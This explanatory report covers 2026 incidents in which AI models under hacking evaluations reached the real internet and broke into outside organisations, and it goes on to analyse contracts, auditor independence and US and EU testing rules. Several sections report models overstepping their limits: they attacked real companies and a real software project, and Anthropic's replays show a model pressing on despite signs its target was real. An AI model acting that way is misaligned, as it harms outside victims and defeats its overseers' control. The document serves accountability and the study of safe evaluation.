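The disclosures began after OpenAI announced an unrelated incident on July 21, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic started checking its records two days later and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24, it had identified the first three incidents. On July 27, it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but reached only two, neither of which had noticed the break-in.

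Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29. Anthropic made a public disclosure the next day, and OpenAI followed on August 4. Meta confirmed its case later that week and promised a full account once it had the facts.

On August 7, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked Irregular whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details".

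Google publicly confirmed three incidents of its own on September 18, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement and only after questions from the Wall Street Journal. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google had kept quiet because the break-ins caused no damage. Google compared them to a bug bounty.

The comparison to bug bounties is weak because companies that run bounties invite people to look for flaws, and Google's model had no such permission. Google also learned of the May break-ins only in late July, so the affected companies could not have received the prompt report that a bounty hunter is supposed to provide.

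Irregular's August 14 statement also gave readers the wrong impression. The firm said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", and by then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had commented. Yet Irregular later told Axios that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it should have known about Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have said that some clients had not yet announced anything.

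The companies also give different accounts of who told the victims. Google says it made sure the three companies knew and that it informed federal authorities. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports that Irregular said it had told the organisations itself in July. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI says affected third parties "were notified" but doesn't say by whom.

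### One issue or several incidents

Irregular says the public disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" and all concern one underlying issue, which began with "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says its first three incidents each happened in a different fictional scenario. Only one involved the company name that matched a real domain.

These accounts agree that an open internet connection was the common cause. But if Anthropic is right about the scenarios, retiring one of them would not have fixed the problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

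Nobody has published the total number of organisations affected. Anthropic's first report and Google's statement each cover three, and OpenAI's and Meta's statements each cover one. That adds up to eight, not counting Anthropic's fourth incident. But Irregular says different models attacked the same real domain, so some developers may be counting the same victim. Irregular is best placed to give a total because it ran the tests for all four developers.

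### The postmortem and its critics

In its August 14 postmortem, Irregular focused on the matching company name, which it attributed to human oversight. It also said that the real domain was not widely known and that new domains can appear after a test has been designed.

Woodward argued that these explanations imply different causes. Irregular may have checked badly, the match may have been hard to find, or the domain may not have existed when Irregular chose the name. Irregular proposed checking names again before each run, which Woodward said would directly address only the last case. A better check could also catch an older match that staff had missed. But no name check would have prevented the Anthropic incidents that didn't involve the matching name.

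Woodward also objected that the firm gave no dates for the incidents, named nobody responsible for the repairs and set no test for whether the repairs had worked. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Zack Korman, who runs the security company Embroidery, called the postmortem "full of excuses".

The Record reported that Irregular did not say whether the affected third parties had been notified. This appears to be mistaken, because Irregular said in its statement that it had made sure they were notified.

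Irregular's main defence is that dangerous behaviour is hard to spot in records of hacking tests because almost everything in them looks like an attack. Existing monitoring software flags legitimate attempts as well as forbidden ones. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed because he considered this monitoring part of the service Irregular sells.

The UK AI Security Institute's experience supports Elze's view that monitoring is possible. In a separate test that began on July 25, the institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some acted outside the permitted network. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute took three days to notice the activity, but Anthropic's earliest incident in an Irregular test went unnoticed for about seven months. The institute published the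 number of incidents and the models involved.

In a report carried by The Indian Express, Lahav argued that the models had made Irregular's error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

### Supplier error or dangerous models?

Many people read the incidents as an ordinary mistake by a supplier. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) contrasts four companies losing control of four models with one badly configured test, which she calls "a story about supplier management". In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) concludes that the details of Google's case point to human error.

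Good evidence supports this reading. No model in Irregular's tests had to break out of a sealed environment, because the connection was already open. The models were told to attack a target and falsely assured that they were offline. Google also says its model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google therefore did not consider this a case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions.

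Anthropic originally took a similar view. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, more detailed tests had convinced it that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

The researchers resumed a run by Claude Mythos 5 from several points, changing the evidence in front of the model each time. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change its behaviour, and Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

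These experiments also weaken Google's argument. One of Anthropic's models had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but when researchers replayed the run, it usually continued attacking. Google's model may be more reliable, but three cases in which it stopped are weak evidence without similar replays.

The British test, in which Irregular had no part, is further evidence that supplier error is not the whole explanation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that a later review found Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. But the set-up may have contributed too, because the institute had not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet.

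"Escape" is the wrong word for what happened in Irregular's tests, but "supplier error" leaves out how the models behaved once they were online. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. A more cautious model might also have prevented harm by stopping when it saw signs that its target was real.

### What Irregular and its clients changed

Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It said it would increase human review of the models' activity, set up a team to challenge its assumptions about security, and document each test's set-up with clients. It also promised a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI said it would contribute. The paper does not appear to have come out by December 2026.

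OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope with outside testers, approves internet access and handles incidents. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the firm's testing process.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, then resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. During the real test, a monitor should alert a person and end any run that goes out of scope.

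Anthropic also wants testers to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of telling them they have no access. If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told it had no access may treat everything it finds as part of the simulation. Testers should also check that each challenge can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.

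Irregular continued to work for large developers after the incidents. In September it reported results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from tests that it says had no access to the public internet, and in November it reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may trust the repairs, or it may have few other firms to choose from.

Moving the tests in-house would not by itself have solved the problem, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes further cases, which Anthropic found in its own evaluation records and disclosed in October.

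### What contracts need to settle

A developer that hires a specialist cannot assume that other clients have checked the specialist's work. Four of the world's largest AI companies used Irregular, yet its tests ran with an open connection for months. Sharing a supplier did have one advantage, because Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing about the fault from Anthropic.

Contracts should say who checks the isolation before each test and require that the developer receive a record of the result. Part of this check is as simple as trying to reach a public website from the test machine. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which recommends verifying containment before resuming activity after an incident. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes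 that the guidance tells operators to expect AI agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The guidance is voluntary and addresses both companies that train models and those that evaluate them, so unless a contract assigns the check, each side could expect the other to do it.

Contracts should also say who tells the victims and how soon. A testing firm may be the only party that knows which clients' models attacked the same organisation, so it needs permission to warn that organisation without waiting for each client to agree. The developer may need to help, because it often holds the transcripts that show what the model took. Neither company needs to identify an unreleased model to warn a victim that someone has used the victim's passwords.

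The Record noted that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Martin reported that Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted them.

A contract between a developer and a tester normally cannot take away a victim's right to sue, but it can determine which of the two ultimately pays. If Irregular promised to cover every loss, it could pay only as much as its money and insurance allowed. If the developer agreed to cover everything instead, Irregular would have less financial reason to be careful.

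Each party could be responsible for what it controls. The testing firm would answer for the network it builds, and the developer for the instructions it writes and the safeguards it switches off. This would work well for a simple technical mistake, but it would be harder to apply to Anthropic's case, where the instructions did not match what the network allowed, unless both companies had signed a description of the set-up before the test began.

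## Rules that would make outside testing more independent

A developer that pays for a test has little reason to write a contract that reduces its control. Outside rules could change who selects the tester, who pays, who sets the scope, who may publish, and who checks the tester. Most rules adopted so far require more disclosure or limit how developers pay testers, but still let the developer choose the tester.

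### Standards from evaluators

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, binds only the forum's members, so a developer that dislikes its rules on payment and conflicts of interest can hire an evaluator that isn't a member.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants rules for the whole industry. Its founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI for seven years, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a nonprofit think tank trying to make outside auditing "effective and universal".

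Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditors would choose their own criteria, could interview staff, and would get access to models' inner workings, training processes and governance records. Some auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict NDA.

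The paper proposes a body to check the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, suggests that professional associations investigate complaints and consider requiring members to give them access to client information. Without that access, an NDA could prevent an association from investigating a member's work.

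### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main safety section.

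The developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a "financial interest" in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The act's definitions do not include "financial interest". Meta, which owns 49 per cent of Scale AI, presumably could not hire it as an auditor.

An ordinary red-teaming contract is harder to classify. If "financial interest" means only shares or debt, a firm could test OpenAI's models and then audit OpenAI later the same year. On a broader reading, the term also covers a firm that hopes for another OpenAI contract and so has a reason to keep OpenAI happy. The ban may also miss conflicts such as Zico Kolter's, because it mentions interests held by the developer and the auditor, not those held by their directors. But the auditor's report must disclose the conflicts of everyone who worked on the audit.

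The audit checks compliance and does not test whether anyone can break the model. Each developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer commits to only one modest outside test in its framework, the auditor may find that it kept its commitment. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A prompt injection that empties one customer's bank account is far below that threshold.

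The same section forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could check for such statements by comparing a system card with the red-team reports behind it, since the act grants auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Such checks could discourage developers from quoting only the mildest findings.

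Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. It may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but must generally describe and justify what it removed. State officials also receive the redacted version.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

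A yearly audit can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, but the Illinois act's audit provisions have no such rule.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Neither requires frontier developers to hire one.

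Under the stricter law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), anyone who audits the AI controls that companies need to comply with state law must join a public register from January 1, 2029. An auditor may not have a financial, business or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count against the auditor, which suggests that pay for other work can. A firm that earned a third of its income from red-teaming a developer would probably fail this test, but one that had done a week's work might pass.

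AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, including assessments they designed for the client. A firm that had red-teamed a model therefore could not audit whether its testing was good enough. It might still be able to audit something unrelated, such as how the developer protects its models from theft, if the red-teaming fees were small. Licensed accountants can satisfy these requirements by following their profession's rules.

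The law also bars individual auditors from negotiating for work with a client during an audit, which covers the kind of job offer that Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 misses. Earlier drafts would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor who expects an offer right after the audit still has a reason to be lenient.

Auditors must give their report to the client, but nobody has to publish it. The report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access. Readers of system cards often lack this information.

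GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the second law, under which the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The state must set the criteria by January 2028. It must consider whether an organisation is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and whether it keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. The organisation can accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses if the fees do not depend on the results.

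SB 813 alone would probably allow a red-team firm to assess a client, because it does not list financial dependence as a reason to disqualify an assessor. The firm would also have to meet AB 1405's stricter conditions if it audited the client's compliance with state law.

An earlier draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. A lenient certifier would therefore have been very valuable to developers. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but need not accept its conclusion. This gives developers less reason to seek a lenient audit, but also less reason to seek any audit.

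### The European code

The European Union asks for outside testing of the models themselves. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led work on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to Kris Yotam's wiki page on the code. They are exempt if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

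The developer still appoints the evaluator. Since the code calls for testing rather than an audit, a developer might satisfy it by hiring a red-team firm that counts as independent. A commercial relationship that could disqualify an auditor in California might therefore be acceptable in Europe.

The think tank interface argued that a developer should be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. A fixed search period would prevent a developer from starting to look just before a launch and then claiming that nobody was available. The think tank also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators.

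### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On September 29, executives of six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor or evaluator. Both commitments are voluntary, and the accord doesn't settle how the outside reviewers would be funded or what access they would get.

By October 15, Anthropic had begun embedding a team from METR. Anthropic's condition that some evaluators should not depend on it financially is stricter than the wording of the Illinois act or SB 813, but Anthropic chooses the evaluators and could change the condition. It is less clear what OpenAI and the other companies have done.

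Embedded evaluators may see things that a contractor with a fixed scope would miss, such as an abandoned test or a dispute among staff about how serious a flaw is, but they may also become too friendly with the people they work beside.

### A common fund that assigns testers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because donations are too small and unpredictable to support enough independent testing. If the fund also assigned testers, as researchers assigned auditors in the Gujarat experiment, a testing firm could not win work by being lenient.

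The table compares such a fund with AVERI's proposals and the American laws.

| Rules | Who selects the tester or auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Who checks the tester or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, under terms that prevent shopping around | The paper urges payment models that make auditors less dependent on the company | A standard process, which the auditor can adjust | The auditor and the company, with redactions | An accreditation programme and an oversight body |
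| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, never by result | The act and the developer's own framework | The developer must publish, with redactions | No dedicated body in the audit provisions |
| California AB 1405 | The client | Normally the client | The client and auditor, within state law | No duty to publish | A state register that can remove auditors |
| California SB 813 | The client, if it wants an assessment | The client may pay, but never by result | Left to the parties | No duty to publish assessments | A state agency that can end a designation |
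| A common fund with assignment | The fund | Developers jointly | The fund, with advice from testers | The fund and the tester, after a fix or a deadline | The fund, through repeat tests |

Such a fund would need enough qualified testers without close ties to the developer. Suppose four firms can run a particular test, and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of having recently worked for the developer. The chance that all four have is 24 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for all ten if there were ten firms. In small fields, the fund might have to use testers with some ties to the developer and disclose those ties. Guaranteed work could encourage new firms to enter, but training specialists takes years.

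Security requirements would further limit which firms the fund could assign. Some weapons tests require government clearance, and others give testers an unreleased model or let the model attack simulated networks. Irregular's incidents show how a careless testing firm can harm outsiders, so the fund would have to vet firms before assigning them.

Every veto gives a developer back some control over the choice of firm, though it might reasonably ask to reject one it considered insecure. If one of five firms is lenient, a random draw selects it 20 per cent of the time. That chance rises to 25 per cent if the developer can first remove one of the others, and to 33 per cent if it can remove two. The fund could require written reasons for a veto and make the final decision itself.

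Large developers could probably afford the fees. In a hypothetical example, a team of five works full-time for three weeks. At $105 an hour, their 600 hours cost $63,000, or $189,000 if management and computing triple the total. Hiring four such teams for each of 40 models a year would cost about $30 million. If six developers split this equally, each would pay about $5 million, which is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Smaller developers would pay less if contributions were based on revenue.

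Administration would add to the cost. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the state's auditor scheme, which did not pay for any testing.

The fund could have a second team repeat 20 per cent of the tests, which would increase its testing budget by a fifth. If the second team had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a careless firm's omissions, the firm would face a 10 per cent chance of exposure on each assignment. Over ten independent assignments, its chance of being exposed at least once would be about 65 per cent.

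Assignment could also delay launches by weeks if a fund started looking for testers only when a model was ready. Assigning teams to developers a year ahead would avoid most of that delay and give testers time to learn each company's systems. The testers would then have to move on before they became too familiar with the company.

Developers might also gain influence over the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the initial funding. The forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets developers decide when to allow one. If contributions were voluntary, a large developer could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report. A law fixing contributions for several years would weaken that threat, but the fund's managers might still come from developers or hope to work for them later.

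Excluding developers from the fund's decisions would deprive it of their knowledge of which tests are practical. SB 813 requires the state's working groups on standards to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may object to rules that favour a rival, but they have less reason to oppose rules that are lenient for every company.

Changing who selects and pays the testers would achieve little if the developer still controlled their access. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that the access an evaluator gets "ends up shaping the entire methodology". A randomly chosen team would learn no more than one hired by the developer if both had three days to test the wrong version. The fund would therefore need to sign the contract as the client, with the right to set minimum access and publish the findings.

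A fund could begin with prompt injection, because repeat tests are relatively cheap and software can often check whether an attack succeeded. Biological testing would be harder to assign at random until more people are qualified to do it.
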